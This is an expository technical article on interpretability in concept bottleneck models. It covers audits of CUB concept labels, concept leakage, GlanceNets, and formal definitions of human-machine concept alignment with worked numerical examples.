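CUB is still the standard benchmark for concept bottleneck models that classify images, and developers usually report progress on it as higher accuracy. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the majority-vote labels match what annotators recorded for individual photographs only about 82% of the time, or 84% when the annotator was certain. A model that reported exactly what the annotators saw would therefore score about 82% on the usual measure of concept accuracy. Models that score 95% must be predicting attributes typical of the species, whether or not they are visible in the photograph. Some of the disagreement is noise, since only one paid worker annotated each photograph, but very high concept accuracy on this benchmark is itself a reason for suspicion.

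Saralajew and colleagues next tested how well classifiers could identify the species from the per-photograph annotations alone. The best was right 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Widely used bottleneck models exceed 70%. The researchers do not regard 37.5% as a ceiling, because an image contains shades of colour and shape that yes-or-no labels discard. The gap still needs explaining, and they looked for its source in two places.

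Label accuracy doesn't show whether a model's predictions depend on information outside the displayed concepts. A concept embedding model, a popular variant, represents each concept by a whole vector but shows the user a single score. Researchers trained a linear classifier on the displayed scores to see whether it could match the model's predictions. With per-photograph labels, the embedding model identified 67.5% of the birds and the classifier only 52.2%. For an ordinary bottleneck model, the figures were 58.2% and 57.2%. A large gap is a failure of faithfulness because the prediction depends on something the explanation omits.

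The other place is the scores themselves. The researchers restricted how much of the photograph each score could draw on, then measured how well a linear classifier could identify the species from the scores:

| What each concept score can draw on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
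| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With patches of 33 pixels, the scores were about as informative about the species as the human annotations are. Adding the label loss to that model raised species accuracy to 55% and cut concept accuracy to 71%. Changing the patch size also required changing the network, so the table doesn't exactly isolate the effect of the field of view, but the drop from 72% to 43% is large.

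Computing concept scores from small patches did not ensure that the scores came from the right part of the image. Each score comes from a known patch, so one can check whether that patch lies near the named body part. In the model trained on majority-vote labels, 80% of the tested head concepts peaked near the head, but only 18% of the body concepts peaked near the body. The head is the best guide to the species, so the model had come to use it to predict concepts about other parts too. With per-photograph labels, the shares were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts, although those for tails and legs remained below 10%.

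In a final test, they blurred the named part and measured the change in its score. The embedding model's score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than when they blurred a random area, yet blurring the part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. Researchers disagree about what such small changes in score mean. Raman and colleagues had found that masking any part of a bird changed this kind of model's concept predictions by about 0.03, less than for an ordinary bottleneck, and took this as a sign that richer representations might help with locality. Saralajew and colleagues interpreted the same small changes as insensitivity to the evidence. Their reading is more convincing because a score for "red wing" should change when the wing is hidden.

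### When a machine supplies the labels

Many recent bottlenecks avoid the expense of annotating thousands of images. A language model lists properties that might distinguish the classes, based on their names. A vision-language model, trained to match images with text, then rates how well each property fits each image, and the concept encoder learns to reproduce those ratings. No person checks whether an image shows the property. The encoder can at best learn how the vision-language model uses the word for each property, so even perfect agreement with the training labels does not show that the reader would use it the same way.

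In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) tested whether label accuracy would fall if they replaced the concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs" or with vocabulary from an article on Roman law. Bottlenecks of a common design still classified over 85% of images correctly on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection.

The explanation is simple algebra. In these models, the concept encoder multiplies the image's features z by a matrix W_c, and the label predictor multiplies the result by another matrix W_f. The prediction is

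W_f W_c z = W z

which is an ordinary linear classifier. Suppose an image has two features, u and v, and the concept scores are A = u + v and B = u − v. A label that depends on 3u can be computed as 1.5A + 1.5B, whatever names A and B have. As long as there are enough different scores, the label predictor can undo the encoder and recover the features.

Tapli and colleagues therefore add a non-linear step to the encoder. Using random strings as concepts then lowers accuracy on the same images by about 25 percentage points. Accuracy is still roughly 60%, compared with 1% for guessing, so it remains a poor sign that the concepts are meaningful. The nonsense test shows that a model can do without a sensible vocabulary, but a score called "striped" could still track stripes perfectly in a model that fails the test.

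The same researchers propose a measure of how well a set of concepts suits a dataset, which can be computed before training a bottleneck. For each image, they take the 100 concepts that the vision-language model rates highest, convert the ratings to probabilities and compute the entropy. The maximum is about 4.61, and a low value means that a few concepts stand out. On the ImageNet subset, the average was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for concepts from Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. On CUB, the attributes chosen by people scored 4.31, only slightly below Roman law at 4.49. The measure can flag a vocabulary that has little to do with the images, but it can't detect a misnamed concept, because swapping the names "striped" and "spotted" would leave every entropy unchanged.

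Espinosa Zarlenga notes that this way of obtaining labels also works only for properties that can be put into words and that the foundation model has learned, which rules out many specialised fields. Even on birds, the concept scores seem to depend little on the parts they are supposed to describe. Raman and colleagues tested a bottleneck of this type on CUB and found it more accurate than their ordinary one, at 74.6% against 67.1%. Masking the relevant part changed its concept predictions by 0.053, about as much as masking an unrelated part (0.052).

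## GlanceNets: alignment with the factors that generate the data

Developers of a concept bottleneck model train each variable to match a concept's annotations without first defining when the variable shares the concept's meaning. Marconato, Passerini and Teso proposed such a definition in *GlanceNets* and built a model of the same name to satisfy it. A year later, Marconato and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, GlanceNets was still the only concept-based model that explicitly optimised for alignment.

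### Two conditions

The definition allows the generative factors to be correlated through shared causes, but changing one must not change another. Since nobody can observe a user's concepts directly, the researchers assume that the user understands some of the factors, which can then stand in for the user's own concepts. This is plausible for a drawing of a simple shape, where the factors are things like size and position. Machine concepts are aligned with the interpretable factors if they meet two conditions:

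- Disentanglement: each interpretable factor has a machine concept of its own, and fixing the factor is enough to fix that concept, whatever values the other factors take.
- Monotonicity: as the factor increases, the machine concept either always increases or always decreases.

The first condition excludes the variable that is half redness and half sports body, and the second excludes the scrambled scale of shades. Alignment still holds if the concepts are reordered or rescaled, or if several of them track the same factor. The researchers describe the conditions as conservative. For example, the conditions exclude a rotated pair of axes because it mixes horizontal and vertical position, though people may still find it intuitive.

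### How a GlanceNet works

GlanceNets extend the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers, called latent variables, and rebuilds the image from them. Its encoder gives each latent variable a mean and a variance instead of a single value, and its decoder rebuilds the image from values sampled from the resulting distribution.

The latent variables z form two groups. The machine concepts z_J correspond to the interpretable factors, and only they reach the classifier. The other variables are opaque and hold the other information the decoder uses to rebuild the image. For each class, the linear classifier multiplies each concept by a weight and adds up the results, so a user can see how much each concept contributed to the label.

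An ordinary variational autoencoder pulls all its encodings towards a single bell-shaped distribution, known as the prior. A GlanceNet has a separate bell-shaped prior for each class, and the centre of each one is that class's prototype. For an image x with label y and annotated factors g, training maximises the average of

log p(x | z) + log p(y | z_J) − β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | y)) − γ Ω(z, g)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards the correct label. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution q is from the prior for the image's class. If both are bell curves with a variance of 1 and their centres are 2 apart, the divergence is 2. A larger β penalizes this divergence more heavily. The penalty Ω grows as the machine concepts differ more from the annotations, and γ sets its weight. This last term applies only to annotated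 images, so people need to annotate only some of the training set.

Researchers often raise β above 1 to encourage disentanglement in autoencoders trained without annotations. GlanceNets aligned best with β at about 1, which the researchers attribute to the annotations used in training. They set γ to 100 or 7,000, depending on the dataset.

### Why images alone are not enough

Without annotations, a model cannot be sure of finding the right factors, however many images it sees. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved this by constructing a second set of factors that explains the images equally well. Suppose a program draws images from two independent factors, G₁ and G₂, which both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

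Z₁ = (G₁ + G₂) / √2

Z₂ = (G₁ − G₂) / √2

These are also independent and follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. A program that receives Z₁ and Z₂, works out G₁ and G₂ from them and then draws as before produces exactly the same distribution of images. But changing G₁ alone changes both Z₁ and Z₂, so a representation that disentangles one pair mixes the factors of the other. The proof extends to any independent continuous factors if we convert each one to a bell curve, rotate them all and convert them back. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that even infinite data would not help.

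The theorem leaves open whether real images have some structure that favours the right factors. To investigate, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, most of them synthetic. The random seed and the training settings affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did, and the researchers found no way to identify the good models without labels.

Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, trained over 52,000 models on four benchmarks with known factors. Training with as few as 100 labelled images gave better disentanglement than training without labels and then using the labelled images only to choose the best model. Both approaches still worked when the labels were noisy or covered only some of the factors. The γ term in GlanceNets follows this work.

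### Scoring alignment with a linear regression

To measure alignment, the researchers adapted an existing measure called DCI, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. They rescale the machine concepts and the factors to run from 0 to 1, then fit a linear regression that predicts the factors from the concepts. The absolute values of its weights form a table, such as this invented one:

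| | Weight for redness | Weight for sports body |
|---|---|---|
| Machine concept 1 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Machine concept 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Dividing each weight by the total for its row gives shares of 0.9 and 0.1 for the first concept, and 0.5 and 0.5 for the second. The entropies of these shares are 0.47 and 1. (With n factors, the logarithm has base n, so the maximum is always 1.) The first row contains 0.8 of all the weight in the table and the second contains 0.2, so the score is

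1 − (0.8 × 0.47 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.42

If each concept had weight for only one factor, both entropies would be zero and the score would be 1. Completeness, which alignment doesn't require, is the same calculation done by column, and it falls when several concepts help to predict one factor.

The score can show that a set of concepts is mixed but misidentify the mixed concept. Suppose concept 1 is exactly redness and concept 2 is half redness and half sports body. The regression recovers redness as concept 1, and body type as twice concept 2 minus concept 1. The rows are then (1, 1) and (0, 2), so the pure concept has an entropy of 1, the blend has an entropy of 0, and the overall score is 0.5. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) raises another objection to using entropy. If a variable reflects one factor well and several others slightly but equally, the many small shares add up to a high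 entropy. The paper gives a counterexample in which a good representation scores only 0.6.

A separate score, explicitness, measures how well the regression fits. It equals 1 − 6 × MSE, where MSE is the mean squared error and 1/6 is the error of random guessing. Alignment and explicitness need to be read together, as the scrambled scale shows. If the four shades are equally common, the scale has zero correlation with redness, so the regression gives it no weight and it drops out of the alignment score. If every other concept is perfect, the alignment score is 1, and the problem shows up only in the explicitness score.

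A good linear fit with one concept per factor implies both conditions, but Marconato and colleagues point out that the reverse isn't true, because a concept can keep rising with a factor but follow a curve. For example, if a factor is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a concept is its tenth power, the concept meets both conditions, but the best straight line gives an explicitness of only 0.72, compared with 0.5 for always guessing 0.5. If the factors are correlated, the regression may also use other concepts to compensate for the curve, which lowers the alignment score. GlanceNets' training encourages a mild curve, because the penalty Ω applies an S-shaped function that maps the concept into the range from 0 to 1 before comparing it with the annotation.

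The review *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) notes that DCI can also use random forests, which can fit curves. But a regressor that can fit any curve can decode a scrambled scale, so DCI no longer tests monotonicity when it uses one. *DCI-ES* (2022) addresses the dependence on the regressor's capacity by adding a measure of explicitness, and it also adds a measure of the representation's size. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) uses this extended version to score features found by interpretability methods.

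### Better alignment at the same accuracy

The main experiment in *GlanceNets* compared the model with an ordinary concept bottleneck model that had the same encoder, on three datasets:

| Dataset | Images | Label to predict | Latent variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Simple shapes that vary in form, size, rotation and position | Which side of a random dividing plane the factors fall on | 7 |
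| MPI3D | Computer-rendered objects held by a robotic arm | One of 10 clusters of similar factors | 21 |
| CelebA | About 127,000 photographs of celebrities | One of 4 clusters of similar attributes | 10 |

The researchers varied the share of annotated training images from 1% to 100% in five steps, which gave 15 comparisons. The two models had similar label accuracy in 14 of them, and GlanceNets had the higher alignment score in 13. Their advantage was up to 15% on dSprites and at least 8% on MPI3D, where both models already scored well with 1% of the images annotated.

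On CelebA, which was harder, GlanceNets had an average advantage of almost 8% over seven runs when all the images were annotated. With 10% annotated, the two models scored about the same. With 1%, both aligned poorly and had very low explicitness.

On CelebA, the two models predicted the annotated concepts almost equally well, even where their alignment scores differed. This is more evidence that concept accuracy is a poor measure of meaning. The test was limited, because the researchers kept only the ten of CelebA's 40 attributes that the bottleneck model could fit best, such as "smiling", "eyeglasses" and four hair colours. They merged the hair attributes before computing the alignment score.

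It is less clear how much of the advantage concerns monotonicity. For dSprites and MPI3D, the researchers used the evaluation code in the software library disentanglement_lib. According to Locatello and colleagues, who released the library, its DCI code fits gradient-boosted decision trees rather than linear models. If the GlanceNets researchers left this unchanged, the scores on those two datasets measure disentanglement but don't show whether a scale is ordered or scrambled. On CelebA they did use linear models, with a penalty on large weights. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024), which also computed DCI with a penalised regression, reports that the strength of the penalty greatly affected the scores. The GlanceNets researchers used one strength, 0.01, for both models.

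All the main models had as many latent variables as annotated factors, so they had no opaque variables. An appendix reports two larger versions for CelebA, with 20 and 40 latent variables, of which ten were still annotated. The 40-variable version also penalised statistical dependence between its variables. Both versions had higher alignment scores on the ten annotated concepts, especially the 40-variable one. The extra variables may therefore help by holding information the decoder uses that would otherwise end up in the concepts, although the penalty could explain some of the improvement in the 40-variable version.

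The researchers also varied one concept at a time in that model and looked at the faces the decoder produced. They left out "bald" and "wearing hat" because the decoder could not reproduce them faithfully.

### Leakage as a change of distribution

The same researchers attribute concept leakage to factors that stay nearly constant in the training images. If these factors vary at test time, the encoder has not learned how to treat them, and its concepts may carry information about them. In the digit-parity experiment, these factors are the digits other than 4 and 5, which are missing from the training images.

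This account also explains why annotating more 4s and 5s does not stop the leak. If being a 4 or a 5 is statistically related to the missing factors, a concept that captures this property more accurately will also carry more information about those factors.

GlanceNets respond by trying to recognise unfamiliar images and refusing to classify them. An image must pass two checks:

- The encoding must lie close enough to at least one class prototype. Each class has its own distance limit, which includes 95% of its training images.
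- The decoder must rebuild the image accurately enough. The limit on the error also includes 95% of the training images.

The second check can catch an image whose encoding lands near a prototype by chance. For example, an 8 might be encoded as if it were a 4, but the decoder has only learned to draw 4s and 5s, so its output wouldn't look like an 8. Since each check rejects 5% of the training images, the two together may reject up to 10%. *Open Set Recognition with Conditional Probabilistic Generative Models* (2020) describes a similar test that replaces the distance limit with a probability under a bell-shaped distribution fitted to each class.

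The researchers tested rejection in two experiments. The first repeated the digit-parity test with a linear classifier. In the second, the encoder learned the shape, size and rotation of dSprites figures that stayed near the centre of the image. The figures then moved towards two opposite corners, and a linear classifier had to predict from the encoder's concepts which corner each figure was near. Leakage is 2 × |accuracy − 1/2|, which is 0% for random guessing and 100% for a perfect classifier.

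| Experiment | Concept bottleneck model | GlanceNet without rejection | Full GlanceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit parity | about 28% | about 30% | about 2% |
| Position of shapes | 80% | 98% | close to 0% |

In the second experiment, position was independent of the factors the encoder had learned, yet the leakage was much larger than in the first. Leakage therefore does not require a statistical relation between the varying and the constant factors. Marconato and colleagues later attributed the result to a failure of disentanglement outside the training data, because if an encoder is trained only on centred shapes, position may affect its other concepts when a shape moves to the edge.

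### What rejection does

The middle column of the table shows that the other parts of the model did not reduce leakage in these tests. In the position experiment, a GlanceNet without rejection leaked more than the ordinary bottleneck. Replacing the GlanceNet's class priors with a single bell curve made little difference to leakage on the digits.

The values in the last column are low largely because the researchers gave each rejected image a random label. In the digit experiment, the model rejected about 85% of the test images. If its concepts leaked 30% of the information about parity on the remaining 15%, the measured leakage would be only 0.15 × 30% = 4.5%, because the random labels contribute nothing. Plots of the encoded dSprites figures support the same conclusion, as the full model's concepts clearly separate the two groups. Rejecting an image prevents a user from receiving a label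 based on those concepts, but it does not change what the concepts mean.

Withholding a label can still be useful. Suppose a GlanceNet learned from photographs of red sports cars and blue vans, and its concept "red" tracks body shape. It might reconstruct a red van poorly, and the user would then receive no answer instead of a misleading one. But the concept would still track body shape, and the user would have no reason to suspect this from familiar photographs, which the model would accept.

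Concepts can also leak on ordinary inputs. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that stores the name of a basketball team in its concept "young" because this helps it predict "male". If such photographs were common in training, both checks would probably accept them. The two leakage experiments in *GlanceNets* tested only images outside the training distribution, so they give no evidence about leaks of this kind.

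### Factors are not yet a user's concepts

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) groups GlanceNets with CoLiDR, a later model that also uses a variational autoencoder to separate the factors of an image before forming concepts. The survey notes that GlanceNets depend on supervision to separate these factors. Marconato and colleagues list the need for annotations as one of two major downsides of their model. It requires a moderate number of annotations, but how to get them from the person who will use the model is still an open problem.

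The other downside is the assumption that generative factors can stand in for human concepts, which fails for a colour-blind user, for example. The researchers suggest that annotations from the intended user could solve this, provided the user's concepts can change independently. They consider the model insufficient when one concept affects another.

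## Alignment as the transfer of names from human to machine concepts

A GlanceNet learns to match the factors that generate an image, but its user may not recognise those factors. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues revised their definition of alignment to also cover the user's own concepts. They based it on a thought experiment in which the user works out what to call each machine concept. Their paper reports no experiments, so we can judge the definition only by working out which concepts it counts as aligned.

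### Two observers and a panel of knobs

The person and the machine observe the same input. At the start, the person's concepts have names, but the machine's are only numbered variables, M₁, M₂ and so on.

Name transfer works as if the person had a panel of knobs, each controlling one property of the input, and a screen showing the machine concepts. Turning a knob is a world intervention. For example, if the input is a drawing of a single shape and the person turns the size knob, only M₃ changes, so they call M₃ "size". When they turn the colour knob, M₁ and M₂ both change. If no other knob affects M₁, they can call it "colour". But if M₂ also changes when they rotate the shape, they have no single word for it. In the simplest case, turning one knob never turns another, even if the two properties usually occur together.

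Developers already do something similar when a model has learned its concepts without labels. They collect or construct annotated inputs, run them through the model and look for matches between the annotations and the machine concepts. If the model was trained on annotations, the annotations supply the names, but Marconato and colleagues still want the user to be able to match each machine concept with one of their own. In a published reply to a reviewer, they call name transfer "purely hypothetical" and say that they don't expect anyone to carry it out in full. They offer alignment as a measurable substitute which, if it holds, implies that name transfer would succeed.

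Only the variables that the user sees need names. In a concept bottleneck model, these are the concepts that the label predictor receives. The opaque variables in a GlanceNet do not need names. With a post hoc explainer, the concepts it extracts from the network's activations need names, but the activations do not.

### The definition

Assume for now that the user understands some of the generative factors. The machine concepts are aligned with these factors if each one shown to the user can be written as

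M_j = μ_j(G_π(j), N_j)

The index map π assigns a generative factor, G_π(j), to each machine concept M_j. The function μ_j converts the value of that factor into a value of the concept, and N_j is independent random noise. There are two conditions:

- D1: Each factor that the user understands has at least one machine concept assigned to it. As long as G_π(j) is fixed, M_j does not respond when someone forces the other factors to new values.
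- D2: As G_π(j) increases, the average of M_j over the noise either always increases or always decreases.

As in *GlanceNets*, several concepts may track the same factor, as when one gives temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit. D1 excludes any concept that also responds to a second factor, even a factor the user doesn't understand. The researchers' theorem that aligned concepts cannot leak relies on this exclusion.

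The noise was not in the GlanceNets definition, which assumed that the factors determine each concept exactly. A trained model is less precise, so it may sometimes give a small square a higher "size" than a large one. D2 allows this as long as the averages are in the right order.

However, the definition doesn't limit the amount of noise. Suppose M equals 1 for a random 51% of red objects and a random 49% of all others. M satisfies both conditions, but its value for one object carries only about 0.0003 bits of information about redness. A concept can therefore be aligned but almost useless, so we also need to measure how informative it is.

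The definition also does not constrain the displayed name of a variable. A variable called "red" that tracks only whether a vehicle has a sports body may be perfectly aligned with body type. The wrong name can be detected from the index map, which assigns the variable to body type. If the user also understands redness, D1 requires another machine concept to represent it.

### From factors to the user's own concepts

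To apply the definition to a particular person, Marconato and colleagues replace the interpretable factors with that person's concepts. In their framework, the person computes these concepts from an input such as a photograph, so changing a concept directly would not change the photograph or the machine's response. To affect either, the person has to change the world in a way that changes what they perceive.

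A human concept may take the same value for several reasons. For example, a wall can look red because of its paint or because of the evening light. If a machine concept responds only to paint, its average response to "red" depends on how often each cause occurs. Marconato and colleagues define the map from human to machine concepts by averaging over the inputs and their causes. Their causal definition therefore depends partly on the population of inputs when it is applied to human concepts, as distributional measures do.

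A reviewer objected that researchers usually can't access human concepts, so they can't generally verify alignment. Marconato and colleagues replied that they mean the concepts people can put into words, so researchers can ask people to annotate examples. They acknowledged that annotation is expensive but considered it necessary for measuring alignment. The reviewer recommended publication but still found the claim that the mathematics captures some elements of human subjectivity rather strong.

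### How far a concept departs from D1

To measure violations of D1, Marconato and colleagues adapt two quantities from *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (2018). Post-interventional disagreement, or PIDA, compares two distributions of a machine concept. In one, someone fixes the factor G_i at a value g and leaves the other factors free. In the other, they also force the other factors to chosen values:

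PIDA = d(p(M_j | do(G_i = g)), p(M_j | do(G_i = g, others = chosen values)))

Here d measures how far apart two distributions are. EMPIDA is the largest PIDA that any setting of the other factors can produce for a given value g, averaged over g.

Suppose the factors G₁ and G₂ are independent, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and M = G₁ + 0.2 × G₂. Let d be the difference between the means.

| Factor fixed | Mean of M, other factor free | Mean of M, other factor forced to 0 or 1 | Largest difference |
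|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ = 0 | 0.1 | 0 or 0.2 | 0.1 |
| G₁ = 1 | 1.1 | 1 or 1.2 | 0.1 |
| G₂ = 0 | 0.5 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| G₂ = 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 or 1.2 | 0.5 |

EMPIDA is 0.1 for G₁ and 0.5 for G₂. The lower value makes G₁ the better match, but D1 requires zero, so M fails.

*Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* also converts EMPIDA to a score from 0 to 1. It divides EMPIDA by the greatest distance between the concept's overall mean and its value for any input, then subtracts the quotient from 1. In this example, the mean of M is 0.6 and its values range from 0 to 1.2, so the greatest distance is 0.6 and the score is 1 − 0.1/0.6, or about 0.83. The variable that is half redness and half sports body scores 0.5.

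Because EMPIDA uses the worst case, it can reveal failures that barely affect accuracy. Suppose a concept detects redness correctly against 999 of 1,000 equally common backgrounds but always outputs "not red" against the other one. If half the objects are red, the concept is right 99.95% of the time. Its EMPIDA for redness is about 0.5, and its score on the scale from 0 to 1 is close to zero. Finding this failure requires a photo of a red object against that background.

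If the factors in a dataset have no common cause, we can estimate EMPIDA from existing images, because selecting images with a given value is then equivalent to setting that value. We can't do this with the collections of red sports cars and blue vans, because they contain no red vans and we therefore can't observe how a concept responds to one.

### Why D1 amounts to disentanglement

Marconato and colleagues call a set of machine concepts disentangled if each concept has a factor for which EMPIDA is zero. They prove that this condition is equivalent to D1.

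If D1 holds, a machine concept depends only on its own factor and on independent noise. With that factor fixed, the concept has the same distribution under every setting of the other factors. Averaging over those settings leaves the distribution unchanged, so the two distributions in PIDA are identical and EMPIDA is zero.

To prove the converse, suppose that EMPIDA is zero for one factor. Then, with that factor fixed, every setting of the other factors gives the same distribution as the average over all settings. All the settings therefore give the same distribution as each other, so the concept does not depend on any other factor.

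The second half of the proof works only if d is zero exactly when two distributions are identical, which is not true of the difference between means. Suppose M equals G₁ when G₂ is 0, but is 0.5 higher or lower at random when G₂ is 1. The mean of M doesn't depend on G₂, so the EMPIDA for G₁ is zero, even though changing G₂ changes how widely M varies. Marconato and colleagues therefore allow distance measures that compare whole distributions.

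The proof also doesn't cover the part of D1 that requires a machine concept for every factor the user understands. If every concept in a model tracked size, each would have an EMPIDA of zero, but the model would have no concept to call "colour". A test for alignment has to check separately for missing concepts.

### What D2 adds

Disentanglement does not restrict the function μ_j. Suppose a shape comes in four sizes, and M equals 3, 1, 4 and 2 for the sizes from smallest to largest. M satisfies D1 because no other factor affects it. But when the user enlarges the shape one step at a time, M falls by 2, rises by 3 and falls by 2 again, much like the scrambled scale of red shades. A user could memorise four codes, but couldn't do that for a factor that varies continuously.

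D2 excludes this scale because its values go both down and up. It also excludes a concept whose average is the same for two different sizes, so that the user couldn't tell them apart. Marconato and colleagues conclude that alignment is strictly stronger than disentanglement.

However, D2 adds very little for a property that is either present or absent. With only two values, any difference between the two averages of M is enough, because the average then either rises or falls from one value to the other. The 112 bird attributes commonly used with CUB are all of this kind.

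D2 also accepts a decreasing function, so a concept named "bone spur" may equal 1 when there is no bone spur and 0 when there is one. Suppose this concept has a weight of −2 in a model that predicts the severity of arthritis. For a healthy knee, the explanation would show that "bone spur" has a value of 1 and lowers the predicted severity by 2. A reader would conclude that the patient has a bone spur and that it is protective. Someone who added a bone spur to the image would see the concept's value fall and discover the reversal, but D2 doesn't require the explanation to show it.

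Barbiero and colleagues give a similar example, in which a translation from "Latin" to "English" concepts passes their test of consistent reasoning even though the Latin words mean the opposite of their English counterparts. They suggest training a simple classifier to find which concepts match, then swapping the Latin names. The same remedy would work for a bone spur concept whose meaning is reversed.

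D2 is also hard to apply to categories that have no order. A program might draw squares, ellipses and hearts, but shape can't "increase" from one to the next. We could number them 0, 1 and 2, but the order would be arbitrary. A model that numbered the same shapes 1, 0 and 2 would fail D2, even though its concept was no harder to understand.

### Alignment between blocks

Marconato and colleagues respond with a second definition, block-wise alignment, which matches groups of machine concepts with groups of factors. Every machine concept shown to the user belongs to one block B, and a map Π assigns a block of factors to it:

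M_B = μ_B(G_Π(B), N_B)

Each block of machine concepts responds only to its own block of factors, but concepts within a block may mix those factors. The function μ_B must be invertible on average, meaning the average values of the machine concepts determine the factors' values. It must also be simulatable, meaning a person can anticipate how a change in the factors will change the concepts.

A model can now represent shape with a one-hot code, three machine concepts that equal (1, 0, 0) for a square, (0, 1, 0) for an ellipse and (0, 0, 1) for a heart. Under the original definition, each concept would satisfy D1 but fail D2, because it has the same value for two of the three shapes. As a block, the concepts identify the shape without putting the shapes in order.

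As another example, suppose a program places an object using horizontal and vertical coordinates, while a model represents its position by distance and angle from a central point. An object 3 units across and 4 up is at a distance of 5 and an angle of about 53 degrees. Moving it 3 units to the left changes the distance to 4 and the angle to 90 degrees. Each machine concept depends on both factors, so D1 fails. But distance and angle together determine the position everywhere except at the central point, which has no angle, so the pair can be aligned as a block if the user can follow the conversion.

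Block-wise alignment also accepts rotated axes, which the GlanceNets definition excluded. Marconato and colleagues regard a rotation followed by a rescaling of each axis as easy enough to understand. They are less sure about conformal maps, which preserve angles but can bend straight lines into curves. A conformal map can be invertible and still too complicated for a person to follow. They also advise against putting "nose shape" and "sky colour" in one block, because a user would struggle to work out how the two had been mixed.

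These judgements all depend on what counts as "simulatable", for which there is no formal test. The journal article says the answer varies with the person's knowledge and cognitive limits. The earlier preprint by Marconato and colleagues adds that user studies can assess simulatability in practice.

Without the simulatability requirement, block-wise alignment would exclude very little. For instance, if we put every factor in one block and every machine concept in another, nothing outside the blocks could interfere, so any invertible encoding would pass, however incomprehensible. The encoding that scrambles sizes into 3, 1, 4 and 2 is also invertible, so only the simulatability requirement could exclude it. The new definition can handle categories and coordinates, but it replaces D2, which we can check by calculation, with a condition that requires evidence about people.

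### Scoring the two conditions separately

The linear DCI score used for GlanceNets measures disentanglement and order together, but it penalises nonlinear relationships. Marconato and colleagues recommend measuring the two conditions separately. For D1, they suggest the interventional robustness score, which estimates EMPIDA from data, or another measure of disentanglement. The result also shows which factor best matches each machine concept, which gives an estimate of the index map.

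For D2, they suggest changing one factor from g to g′ while keeping the others fixed, and repeating this for many pairs of values. They then compare two distances:

|g − g′|² and ‖E[M | do(G = g)] − E[M | do(G = g′)]‖²

The first distance is the squared change in the factor, and the second is the squared change in the average machine representation. The proposed score is the Spearman rank correlation between them, which is 1 if the pairs have the same order under both distances. The table shows this score for five sizes, numbered 1 to 5, and a simpler alternative, the rank correlation between the sizes and the values of M themselves.

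| Values of M for the five sizes | Satisfies D2? | Correlation of distances | Correlation of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | yes | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | yes | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 | no | 0.72 | 0.90 |

The proposed score is slightly lower for a steep but perfectly ordered scale than for one with its top two values reversed, because it tests whether bigger changes in size produce bigger changes in M rather than whether M keeps rising or falling. It does detect severe scrambling, giving the four-size scale 3, 1, 4, 2 a score of −0.9. For a single concept, the simpler correlation tests D2 better, and its sign also shows whether the scale runs backwards. But the distances still work when several machine concepts represent one factor.

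Both conditions become harder to check as the number of concepts grows. Twenty yes-or-no factors have over a million combinations, and EMPIDA depends on the worst of them. Marconato and colleagues told the reviewers that EMPIDA's computing time grows only linearly with the number of examples, and that tests need not cover every combination. For example, someone using a model to classify apples as ripe or unripe may need "red" to be aligned but not "blue". One reviewer asked for a probabilistic guarantee on such estimates, which the published article doesn't provide. According to the article, no existing measure suits block-wise alignment.

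Some experiments support measuring different aspects of alignment separately. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) studies alignment between the concepts of different models and divides it into four properties. In tests on synthetic and real data, translating one model's concepts into another's did not reliably make the concepts consistent, or vice versa. On the real data, concepts could also have matching distributions without agreeing on individual inputs. The overall alignment score from the paper's benchmark agreed with people's judgements in a controlled study. However, these results don't test D1 or D2 directly.

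### How many labelled examples a name costs

Alignment could also reduce the work of attaching names to machine concepts. Suppose a post hoc explainer translates a network's internal variables into ten yes-or-no human concepts. Marconato and colleagues want this translation to be invertible, so that we can restate any explanation in the network's own variables without losing information.

Ten yes-or-no concepts have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If the network represents them in an arbitrary but invertible way, each combination has its own internal code, and knowing the codes for some combinations may not help identify the rest. The explainer may therefore need up to 1,024 labelled examples, one for each combination. If the network's variables are aligned with the human concepts, about ten examples are enough, because someone can change one concept at a time and see which variable changes. In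 general, the number of examples can grow as 2ˡ for l arbitrarily encoded concepts, but only in proportion to l for aligned ones.

The argument compares aligned variables with arbitrarily encoded ones, but a real network's variables may be neither. If their encoding follows a simple pattern, the explainer can learn it from far fewer than 1,024 examples. The smaller figure, for aligned variables, assumes that someone can change each concept separately and that noise does not obscure the response.

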